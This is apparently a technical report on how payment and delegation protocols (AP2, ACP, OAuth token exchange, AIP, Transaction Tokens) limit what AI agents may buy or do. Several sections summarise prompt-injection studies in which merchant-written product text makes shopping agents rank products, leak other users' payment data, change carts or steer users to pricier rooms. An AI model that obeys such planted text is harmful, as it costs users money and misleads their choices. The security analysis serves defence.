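A payment is easier to limit than most tasks because software can compare its payee and amount with what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which runs as an extension to A2A, sets these limits with mandates, signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. An assistant that books a hotel over A2A still needs an access token to show who is calling, in addition to the mandate that shows what it may buy.

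Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026. That month it also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the move keeps AP2 independent of any one platform, and PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April. According to the FIDO Alliance, its Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, points out that the group starts from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google.

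### A hotel booking with the user present

Suppose a user wants a $1,000 room at the Hotel Miradouro in Lisbon and is there to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the booking takes these steps:

1. The assistant, which AP2 calls the shopping agent, agrees the details with the hotel. The hotel signs the finished checkout, including the room and the price.
2. The assistant gets the user's payment options from a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and selects a card.
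3. The assistant fills in a checkout mandate and a payment mandate and passes both to a trusted surface, a screen that must not rely on a language model.
4. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user. If the user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
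6. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
7. The hotel's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

There are two mandates so that each company sees only what it needs. The hotel has to know which room the user approved, while the credential provider mainly needs the payee and the amount. Decoded, the payment mandate might look like this:

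```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": {
    "id": "hotel-1",
    "name": "Hotel Miradouro",
    "website": "https://miradouro.example"
  },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 100000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": {
    "id": "card-1", "type": "card", "description": "Card 4242"
  }
}
```

The amount is in cents. `transaction_id` is a hash of the checkout that the hotel signed, and the checkout mandate contains the same hash. If the hotel changes the room or the price after the user approves, the hashes no longer match and the payment should fail.

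The signature can come from the user's key or from the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval, so the hotel and the credential provider have to decide whether to trust it.

### The same booking with the user absent

Now suppose the hotel is full, and the user wants the assistant to book the room if one becomes free in the next two weeks. The user cannot approve a final checkout because there isn't one yet. They sign two open mandates instead, which set limits. The assistant later signs the final, or closed, mandates with its own key. The open payment mandate might contain:

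```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 100000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "hotel-1", "name": "Hotel Miradouro" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", ... } },
  "iat": 1796464800,
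  "exp": 1797674400
}
```

The last constraint links this mandate to the open checkout mandate, which lists acceptable rooms and merchants. `cnf` holds the assistant's public key. This makes the mandate sender-constrained, so only the assistant can use it to sign a purchase. The format also lets the assistant reveal only part of a mandate. If the user had approved five hotels, the assistant could show each hotel only its own name.

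When a room becomes free, the assistant sends the open and closed mandates together. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits, and the hotel checks the room against them. Either must refuse if it finds a type of limit it does not recognise. The hotel can also bring the user back to approve the purchase directly, for example if the request was too vague.

| | User present | User absent |
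|---|---|---|
| Who signs the limits | No separate limits | The user |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| Who checks the checkout mandate | The hotel | The hotel, including the user's limits |
| Who checks the payment mandate | The credential provider and sometimes the card network | The same, including the user's limits |
| Expiry | Optional | As short as the task allows |

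AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives the advice on expiry but sets no maximum lifetime. The open mandates in the documentation's samples last one hour, but this mandate has to last 14 days. A short lifetime can't protect a purchase that may happen at any time in two weeks, so most of the protection has to come from the limits on payee and amount.

The units of those limits are easy to get wrong. AP2 defines the ceiling on a single payment in cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The example for a budget across several payments is 1000.00, which presumably means $1,000. A developer who writes that budget in cents, as 100000, could let the agent spend $100,000.

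AP2 also doesn't yet cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If the assistant delegates the hotel booking to another agent, that agent cannot use the assistant's mandate because it doesn't have the assistant's key. The user would have to approve a separate mandate for the booking agent.

### What a stolen mandate could still buy

Mandates sometimes travel where A2A would not allow an access token. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online catalogues and checkouts that works with AP2, puts both mandates in the body of the checkout request, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. They could end up in logs there, but a thief can do much less with them than with a bearer token:

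| What the thief has | What they could buy |
|---|---|
| The mandates for the finished $1,000 booking | Only the user's own room, perhaps paid for twice |
| The payment token for that booking | The same |
| The open mandates without the assistant's key | Nothing |
| The open mandates and the assistant's key | A room at the Hotel Miradouro for up to $1,000 |
| The same, if the user set no payee limit | Up to $1,000 at another merchant |

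These results assume that every company makes the checks AP2 requires. In the fourth row, the thief could book the room under their own name, because AP2's standard limits cover items, quantities and merchants but not guests. In the last row, a thief who runs a shop could ignore the limits in the checkout mandate, because the merchant checks them. Only the payment mandate's limits, which the credential provider checks, protect the user against a dishonest merchant.

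The thief might also be able to book more than once. AP2 forbids the assistant to sign a second purchase under the same open mandates unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, but a thief with the assistant's key would ignore this rule. Credential providers and payment processors may reject the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If neither does, the thief can repeat the booking, as the dishonest agent in the holiday example could repeat its charges.

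An attacker who can influence the agent can do as much as someone who has stolen the key. A dishonest hotel can do less, but it could still overcharge up to the spending limit.

Users cannot easily cancel an open mandate. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but this doesn't help much if the agent itself can't be trusted. The credential format has an optional field that can point to a list of revoked credentials, but AP2's steps for verifying a mandate don't include checking such a list. The surest way to stop a stolen mandate is probably to have the credential provider or the bank block the card.

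### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and Mastercard's agent tokens

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) describes how an agent using ACP creates a checkout session at the merchant, updates it as the order changes, and then completes or cancels it. To pay, the agent's platform asks a payment company for a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token.

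Such a token might allow the Hotel Miradouro to charge up to $1,000 within the next 30 minutes. The hotel never receives the card number, and no other merchant can charge the token. However, the user presses a button on the agent's platform rather than signing anything, so the hotel must trust that the platform showed them the right details.

Mastercard announced its Agentic Tokens in April 2025. They build on network tokens, which already replace card numbers in phone wallets. A network token typically works for many purchases, but each online payment also needs a new single-use code. The bank can block the token without replacing the card.

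| | AP2 mandate | ACP payment token | Mastercard agent token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Named in the final mandate; optional limit in an open one | One merchant | Depends on the rules for the token |
| Amount | Exact in the final mandate; optional ceiling in an open one | Maximum | Depends on the rules for the token |
| Expiry | Optional for the final mandate; short for an open one | Set for each token | Usually long, with a fresh code per payment |
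| Reuse | One checkout, unless the user allows repeats | One purchase | Many purchases |
| Revocation | No required check | The platform can cancel it through Stripe | The bank can block it |
| Proof of approval | Signature from the user or the agent's provider | The platform's record | Separate, for instance through Verifiable Intent |

For a single purchase with the user present, ACP's token limits what a thief can do about as well as AP2's mandates do, and it is simpler. AP2's advantages are the evidence it leaves and the ability to set limits before the agent has found anything to buy. Mastercard's token is closer to a card that only an agent can use, so it depends more on whoever sets the spending rules.

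### Tests of replay and faulty code

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated attacks in which someone used a valid mandate twice or sent it to the wrong merchant. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. The researchers then added a check that ties each mandate to a task, agent and merchant, and another that records its unique number so that it works only once. Together the added checks stopped every attack, rejected no legitimate requests and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

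The outcome is not surprising, since a verifier that doesn't keep count can't detect a repeat. The useful finding is that keeping count adds little overhead. Version 0.2, released two months later, ties each final mandate to one checkout. This should prevent most redirection, but refusing overlapping mandates is still optional.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2's Python samples and specification. The researchers confirmed one on a running system, where a merchant's server answered a client that had not logged in. They found the others by reading the code. One of these is a race condition in which the sample may redeem a token while the token's status is changing. The paper also blames the specification for leaving payee limits unenforced. This criticism is only partly fair. AP2 requires the check whenever a mandate contains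 a payee limit, but it doesn't require users to set one.

AP2 can also work with x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports five attacks that left a seller unpaid or a buyer without the service they had paid for.

### Manipulation before the user signs

A shopping agent's language model reads product descriptions, which merchants can write themselves, before anyone signs a mandate. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on an earlier version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When one product's description contained an instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. Without such an instruction, it never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials. In another test, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten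 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%.

A larger test came from the three researchers behind the holiday-booking critique. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attacked Google's unmodified sample agent for purchases with the user present:

| What the merchant's text did | Success |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 45 of 50 (90%) |
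| Told the agent to change the contents or price of the cart, or who receives the money | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Made a claim that led the agent to choose a more expensive product | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The first two rows are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, and the third is for its successor. The rates also depend on the wording of the planted text. The researchers rewrote it twice, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 60% and then to 90%.

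The 90% figure mostly reflects a missing check in the sample. The credential provider answered requests about any user's email address, and Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check would stop the leak. The agent also received only card descriptions, such as the last four digits, not full card numbers. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, and an engineer was working on it when the paper came out.

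The human-present sample leaves the mandate's limits empty. To find out how much limits would help, the researchers took the results of successful attacks on 27 models and ran them through AP2's own software for checking limits:

| Result of the attack | Cases | Would a limit have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a different merchant | 634 | Yes, a list of allowed payees stopped all of them |
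| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Yes, a ceiling at the original price stopped all of them |
| An extra item appears, but the total stays the same | 597 | No, the ceiling accepted all of them |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | Only if the ceiling was tight |

These results are good evidence for narrow limits, although they come from recorded attacks, not from an agent running with the limits in place.

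The limits themselves can also be wrong. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk. In one of their five demonstrations, a user asks for a camera that costs no more than $50:

1. Someone has changed the instructions of the sub-agent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
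2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the assistant writes an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no payee limit.
4. The trusted surface shows these terms as normal headroom, and the user approves them.
5. The merchant charges $80, and every signature is valid.

The user could have refused at the fourth step, because the $80 was on the screen. But the explanation came from the merchant, and the assistant gave no warning. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface reject any ceiling above the user's stated maximum, using ordinary software that merchant text cannot influence. This should work when the user gives a number, but the trusted surface has to get that number from the user, not the agent.

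In another demonstration, a thief with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. In Google's sample, the agent can fill in the risk information that accompanies a payment. The thief reports a low risk and claims that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check, so the payment goes through without one. A signature from the trusted surface on this information would prevent that.

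The researchers ran all five demonstrations on systems they had built themselves, with the weaknesses the attacks needed. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how many companies would make the same mistakes.

### Approval of an unfair choice

A signature proves that the user approved a purchase, but not that the user was shown the options fairly. Suppose the Hotel Miradouro has a standard room for $700 and a superior one for $1,000, and its description falsely states that the superior room has replaced the standard one. If the assistant recommends the $1,000 room and the user approves it, the room, price and payee will all match the mandate, even though the user was misled.

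This was the third attack in the tests by Louck and colleagues, and it is the hardest to stop because the planted text contains no instruction. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Among models from other companies, it succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5 often offered to check the claim with the merchant first, so training can evidently help.

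Google's consumer assistant refused to follow the planted sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. A page without the sentence never changed the recommendation. Shopping agents usually get product descriptions by fetching them, so the web page result is more relevant.

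The AP2 documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to protect the offer from tampering and on the mandate's limits to cap the user's loss even if the agent chooses badly.

This approach makes sense for a protocol that has to work with anyone's language model, and the tests of payee lists and ceilings support it. But it protects the user's money better than the user's choice. In the hotel example, a $1,000 limit allows the full $300 overspend. The approval screen may not help either, because a mandate records the chosen room but not the alternatives. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* makes the related criticism that neither AP2 nor ACP specifies what evidence a person needs before approving an agent's action.

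Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request, unless the user has set a budget. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts in their test, whereas checks on the cart's structure flagged none. It also interrupted 16 of the 24 legitimate purchases, the ones where the user had not set a budget.

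A budget therefore reduces consent fatigue but removes the protection for purchases within it. The hotel could still steer a user with a $1,000 budget from the $700 room to the $1,000 one. A better prompt would show the cheaper room next to the recommended one, with its availability taken directly from the hotel's booking system. This would expose a false description unless the hotel also falsified the availability data.

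### Real use and liability

People have little practical experience with AP2. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, not even a prototype. ACP reached consumers in September 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers.

AP2 is meant to give card networks and banks evidence for disputes. It leaves the dispute procedure to them and does not decide who pays for a wrong purchase. The merchant can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the credential provider can produce the payment mandate. The shared hash shows that the two mandates belong to the same purchase.

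The evidence is most useful when a payment breaks the mandate's rules. If the hotel charges $1,200 under a $1,000 mandate, the records show that the hotel or the credential provider failed to make a required check. The evidence is less useful if a thief used the assistant's key, because the signatures look genuine and the user has to show that someone else made the purchase.

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase within a signed mandate may not count as unauthorised, because the user gave the agent permission to buy. Under the EU payment services directive PSD2, a record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment.

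Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate for a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace, even if a separate seller set the price and supplied the goods. If something goes wrong, the user can probably still complain to the marketplace, but the signed records may not identify the seller responsible.

In the misleading room description example, the evidence would favour the hotel, which could show a checkout it had signed, a mandate with the user's approval and a receipt for the right amount. None of these records contains the false sentence, and the hotel can delete it after the sale. To have a good chance in a dispute, the user would need a copy of the description as the assistant read it, but AP2 does not require anyone to keep one.

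## Proposals for tokens bound to one task

Most tasks outside payments have no fixed payee or amount to put in a mandate, and an ordinary token contains little information about which task it is for. The Lisbon token from the first section permits `trips:book` for five minutes, so the assistant could use it to book any trip. Several designs would tie a token to one task and to the agents working on it. One is an established OAuth standard, and the others range from working software to a sample token in a blog post.

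### Token exchange and the list of agents

With token exchange, an agent trades the token it received for a new one that suits the next service. The IETF published the standard, RFC 8693, in January 2020. Suppose for now that one authorisation server serves every company in the Lisbon booking. To call the airline's agent, the booking agent sends that server a request like this, decoded here:

```
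grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=eyJhbGci...
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=eyJraWQi...
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource=https://agent.airline.example/
scope=flights:search flights:book
```

The subject token is the one that came with the assistant's request, and it identifies the user. The actor token identifies the booking agent. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The airline's agent then does the same to reach the airline's seat system, and the scope shrinks at each step:

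| Who presents the token | To whom | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Booking agent | `flights:search flights:book hotels:book` |
| Booking agent | Airline's agent | `flights:search flights:book` |
| Airline's agent | Seat system | `flights:book` |

Decoded, the last token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example/",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://seats.airline.example/",
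  "scope": "flights:book",
  "iat": 1796464920,
  "exp": 1796465220,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.airline.example/",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent.booking.example/",
      "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim still identifies the user. The outermost `act` claim identifies the agent presenting the token, and each `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous agent in the chain. The seat system can therefore determine whose trip this is, which it could not do from an A2A message alone.

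Much of this is optional. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but leaves each authorisation server free to issue a new token that is no narrower than the old one. The server may also leave out `act`, in which case the token lets the agent impersonate the user and the seat system can't detect that an agent is involved.

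The seat system may base its decision only on the token's main claims and the outermost actor. It must treat the list of earlier agents as information only, so it can't refuse a booking because it distrusts the assistant. An authorisation server could refuse the exchange for that reason.

The list also doesn't prove that every agent on it took part, because the authorisation server signs the token as a whole and nobody signs the individual steps. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine steps from both into a chain that never happened. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record the chain, with different rules on how much of it each recipient sees.

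Revocation is also a weakness, because the standard does not link the new token to the old one. Suppose every token lasts five minutes, and the user revokes the assistant's token after one minute, just after the booking agent has exchanged it. The booking agent's new token works until minute 6. If the airline's agent exchanges that token at the last moment, the one it receives works until minute 11, ten minutes after the user withdrew permission. The authorisation server could shorten this delay by giving no token a later expiry than the one it replaces, or by checking before each exchange that the user has not withdrawn permission.

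### Crossing from one company to another

In reality the booking company and the airline have separate authorisation servers. Jones and colleagues place no requirements on how such servers come to trust each other. The IETF's newer answer is identity chaining, which DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains step by step. In the Lisbon booking it would work like this:

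1. The booking agent sends its token to the booking company's authorisation server and asks for access to the airline.
2. That server returns a grant, a short-lived signed statement addressed to the airline's authorisation server.
3. The booking agent presents the grant there.
4. The airline's server checks the grant and issues an access token for the airline's agent.

For the fourth step, the airline must have the booking company's public key and have decided to accept its grants. It must also work out which of its customers `user-4821` is and what `flights:book` means in its own system. If 20 travel companies all accepted requests from one another, they would need 20 × 19 = 380 of these one-way arrangements. A shared identity provider or an industry body could reduce that number, but somebody would have to run it.

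*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) had reached the queue for publication as an IETF standard by August. The specification will probably work best for companies that already have contracts. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms were built for one trust domain and a few hops, and that they handle authority poorly when agents keep delegating to other agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that OAuth has no consistent way to describe the acting agent across its token types.

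### Policies on named tools, which work today

Neither token exchange nor identity chaining connects a token to an A2A task. Most systems today let an agent use certain tools regardless of the task it is working on. AGNTCY, a project that builds open infrastructure for agents, calls this "standing authority".

AGNTCY's software already enforces this kind of authority with some precision, under the name task-based access control. An administrator writes rules for the agent that makes the calls. Each rule lists tools by their real names, such as `gmail_find_email`, and allows or denies them. A rule can also require approval. For the booking agent, the rules might be:

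| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| `search_flights` | Allow |
| `book_flight` | Allow, needs approval |
| `cancel_flight` | Deny |

When the agent calls `book_flight`, the software holds the call and sends a notification to a person's registered device. The notification shows which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it is trying to use. If the person doesn't respond within a short time, the call fails.

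The software checks the rules at every call. If all of an agent's calls pass through this check, an administrator who denies `book_flight` at 10:00 stops the agent's next booking, even if its token lasts until noon. But the rules apply to the agent, not to its tasks. If they allow `search_flights`, the agent may use it for the Lisbon trip, another customer's trip or no trip.

### The token with a task identifier

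Authority for a single task would need another kind of token. AGNTCY published a sample in August 2026, with a warning that its software does not issue such tokens. Adapted to the air miles from the three-agent chain, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.miles.example/",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "exp": 1796465220,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." },
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.airline.example/",
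    "act": { "sub": "https://agent.booking.example/" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-c-118", "contextId": "ctx-c-52" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "locations": ["https://miles.example/"],
    "miles": 12000
  }]
}
```

The new part is `a2a`, which names the task. `cnf` again ties the token to a key, here the airline agent's.

AGNTCY lists three pieces that somebody still has to build:

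- **A declared operation.** Since an A2A request has no field for the skill, the client agent would state in the message's metadata which skill, actions and resources it expects to use. The statement could only reduce what the client was already allowed to do. Otherwise a client could give itself permissions by claiming them.
- **A bridge between approvals.** When a tool needs approval, the remote agent would move its A2A task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` instead of letting the call fail. The request could then travel up the chain to the user.
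- **A task authorisation profile.** This would define the token's format, how a service checks it, and whether the agent may use it more than once during the task.

The declared operation looks easiest to introduce, because A2A already supports extensions and an agent that doesn't recognize this one can ignore it. The declaration would let the booking agent reject a request immediately instead of discovering an hour later that the task requires a forbidden tool. As with a skill field, the booking agent would still have to check each action against the declaration.

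The profile is harder because, in AGNTCY's account, the authority ends when the task does, but the loyalty company cannot tell when that happens. Task `task-c-118` exists on the airline's server, and only clients with access to the task can look up its state. So the airline would have to notify the loyalty company when the task ends, or the loyalty company would have to issue tokens so short-lived that it hardly matters if they outlast the task.

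*OAuth Mission* (2026), an individual IETF draft, comes closer to solving this. The authorisation server keeps a record of the approved job, called a mission, and issues tokens only while the mission is active. Tokens already issued work until they expire, so if each lasts five minutes, access can continue for up to five minutes after the mission ends, unless the services also check the mission's state before each action.

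### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all of these designs, an agent has to ask a server for a narrower token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), in which the agent narrows the token itself, without contacting the issuer. The protocol builds on Biscuit, an existing format in which a token consists of signed blocks and a holder can add blocks but not remove or change them.

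One of Prakash's examples has three levels of authority:

| Block | Who signs it | Tools | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The party that starts the chain | All | $5.00 |
| 1 | Main agent, for a research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent, for a temporary helper | Search | $0.10 |

The service checks every signature and allows a call only if it satisfies every block. If Sᵢ is the set of actions that block i permits, the token permits

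S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂.

An intersection can't be larger than any of its parts, so the research agent can't give its helper email access by adding a block with broader permissions. Block 0 also sets an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, three by default. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with its result and cost.

Macaroons, an earlier kind of token, also let the holder add restrictions, but a service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon, and with that key it can also forge one. Biscuit avoids this problem by using public keys, which makes it better suited to agents from different companies.

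The spending limit applies to each token separately, and the service does not add up what the agent has already spent. Under a $0.50 limit, the research agent could create 100 helpers with $0.10 each, and together they could spend $10 without any of their tokens failing a check. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

Public keys don't remove the need for agreements between companies either. The airline's server can verify that the booking company signed block 0, but the airline must still decide whether that company may grant access to its seats. AIP removes the need to contact an authorisation server, but companies still have to make the 380 decisions about whom to trust.

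In A2A, the protocol puts its token in the task's metadata instead of a header, so developers would have to remove the token before the agent's model reads the request.

### What AIP costs and which attacks it stopped

Prakash measured the protocol on one laptop, with programs in Rust and Python:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token with no delegation chain | 0.049 ms (Rust), 0.189 ms (Python) |
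| Checking a token with five delegations | 0.745 ms (Rust), 0.447 ms (Python) |
| Size of a token with five delegations | 2,448 bytes (Rust), 2,196 bytes (Python) |
| Time added to a call to an MCP tool | 0.22 ms (simple), 0.18 ms (chained) |
| Time added to a job for two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

The overhead is negligible compared with that of running a language model. The Rust token grows by about 386 bytes per delegation, so around 20 delegations would fill the 8 KB that web servers commonly allow for headers. However, all the traffic stayed on one machine, and the last measurement comes from only ten runs.

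Prakash did not compare AIP with OAuth and leaves that to future work. Fetching a new token from a server over the internet probably takes tens of milliseconds, which is also short compared with model calls of one to two seconds. A stronger argument than speed for narrowing tokens locally is that an agent can create a helper even when the authorisation server is down.

The security test consisted of six attacks with 100 attempts each:

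| Attack | Stopped by AIP | Stopped by a plain signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the token's scope | 100% | 100% |
| Delegating more often than allowed | 100% | 0% |
| Using an expired token | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | 100% | 100% |
| Delegating without giving a reason | 100% | 0% |
| Altering the token | 100% | 100% |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but these amount to roughly six results, because a program that rejects an expired token once will reject it every time. The plain JWT failed twice because it had no rules on delegation depth or reasons, and a developer could add both to an ordinary token. AIP's rule on reasons accepts any text that isn't empty, so an attacker could satisfy it with a single letter.

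OAuth's token exchange can record the chain of delegation in nested `act` claims, which Prakash overlooks in saying that it leaves no record. AIP's record is still better evidence, because each agent signs its own step.

AIP has no working revocation, and the sample software does not check for cancelled keys. Someone who copies a finished token can use it until it expires, unless the connection has further protection. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so an agent working on the overnight sales report would need someone to issue it a new token at least every hour.

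### Transaction Tokens inside one company

A request to the booking agent may pass through a dozen internal programs. If they all handle the original access token, any one of them could expose it by writing it to a log file. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the program that receives the request exchange the access token for a transaction token, which contains the user, the purpose and details such as the price. The other programs pass along the transaction token instead of the access token, and cannot change it.

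A transaction token is expected to last minutes or less. Someone who steals one can't use it as an access token or raise the price. In a long job, each new internal call starts with another short-lived token, so the overnight report would use many.

The design works only within one trust domain, usually one company, where a single service issues the tokens. When a booking needs the airline, *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, 2026) would let the company exchange the transaction token for a grant, following the steps for identity chaining. According to DeCock, the authorisation server first removes internal details that the airline should not see.

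The main draft was nearly finished in August 2026. The working group had agreed on it and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token whenever one agent hands over to another, while keeping the original user and actor. It is an individual draft, and its May version was set to expire on 23 November.

### A request for approval that no agent can rewrite

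In the three-agent chain, the booking agent could shorten or distort the airline's request for miles before the user saw it. DeCock describes an early draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, that would prevent this. The service that holds the miles writes the request for approval:

1. The airline's agent tries to spend 12,000 miles.
2. The loyalty company refuses and returns a signed description of the payment.
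3. The agents pass the description back along the chain. If one of them changes it, the signature no longer matches.
4. The client presents it to the loyalty company's authorisation server, which asks the right person to approve.
5. The server issues a token for exactly this payment.
6. The airline's agent tries again with the token, and the loyalty company compares the two.

This proposal best fits the air miles problem because the user approves what the loyalty company will actually do. The new token still passes back through the booking agent, so it should be tied to the airline agent's key. As with any pause for approval, the user must also be available to respond.

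Kasselman and colleagues take a similar view of approvals in their draft on agents. They say a click on "yes" in the agent's own window must not count as authorisation until an authorisation server has turned it into a grant. They suggest using an existing OpenID standard to send the question to the user's phone, but admit that the standard fits poorly when the question comes up mid-task. Their draft is informational, so it recommends ways to combine standards without creating a new one. The July version expires on 7 January 2027.

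### Too many drafts for one working group

These proposals are a small selection. At a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher, one of the three people behind Transaction Tokens, presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, including seven on the mechanics of delegation. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Fletcher said that the user and actor claims were not enough to represent agents, and another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. The name AIP was also in dispute because several groups had chosen it.

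A developer should therefore be careful about building on any one of the individual drafts. Flanagan points out that a working group can discuss a proposal without adopting it. Kasselman told the June meeting that some changes could help existing OAuth systems soon, while replacing the underlying infrastructure might take nearly a decade.

### Credentials from the user's wallet

The A2A extension for verifiable credentials instead deals with whether an agent or its user has some qualification that a third party can confirm. In DSR Corporation's example, an airline's agent accepts a corporate booking agent because a travel association has certified it. The two companies need no earlier relationship, as long as the airline trusts the association.

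The airline's agent lists the extension as supported on its Agent Card. When it needs proof, it pauses the task and attaches a structured request to its message. The client agent can forward the request to a wallet app on the user's phone or answer from its own wallet. The holder signs the reply together with a number from the request, so nobody can reuse the reply for a later request.

This makes the request more precise than free text, and the user doesn't have to give the chain a reusable token. But a certificate identifies its holder without specifying what they may do in this task. An airline that accepts the travel association's certificate still has to decide how many seats the agent may book.

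a2aproject has hosted the extension since 14 May 2026 as an experiment, with a first draft that may still change in incompatible ways. To become official, it has to meet the project's maturity requirements and win a vote of A2A's Technical Steering Committee.

### How the designs compare

| | Token exchange | AIP | Transaction Tokens | AGNTCY's task token | Credential extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
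| Chain of identity | Optional list of agents | Each agent signs its step | User and original request | List of agents | Only the credential's holder |
| Narrowing | By the server, if its policy says so | By any holder | By the company's token service | By the approver | None |
| Expiry with the task | No | No, usually within an hour | Roughly, within minutes | Planned | No |
| Revocation | Not passed on | Not enforced | Relies on short lifetimes | Undefined | Depends on the credential |
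| Proof of key | Optional | Not for the finished token | Separate | Yes | Yes |
| Across companies | With identity chaining | If the service trusts the first signer | With a further draft | Undefined | If the service trusts the issuer |
| Status in 2026 | Standard since 2020 | Paper and open-source code | Draft near completion | Sample only | Experiment |

No single approach offers every benefit. A company that runs all its own agents can get most of the benefits now by combining token exchange with short lifetimes, key-bound tokens and structured permissions. It can add rules on named tools for quick changes. Between companies, identity chaining looks like the safest choice because it is almost a standard and uses authorisation servers that companies already have.

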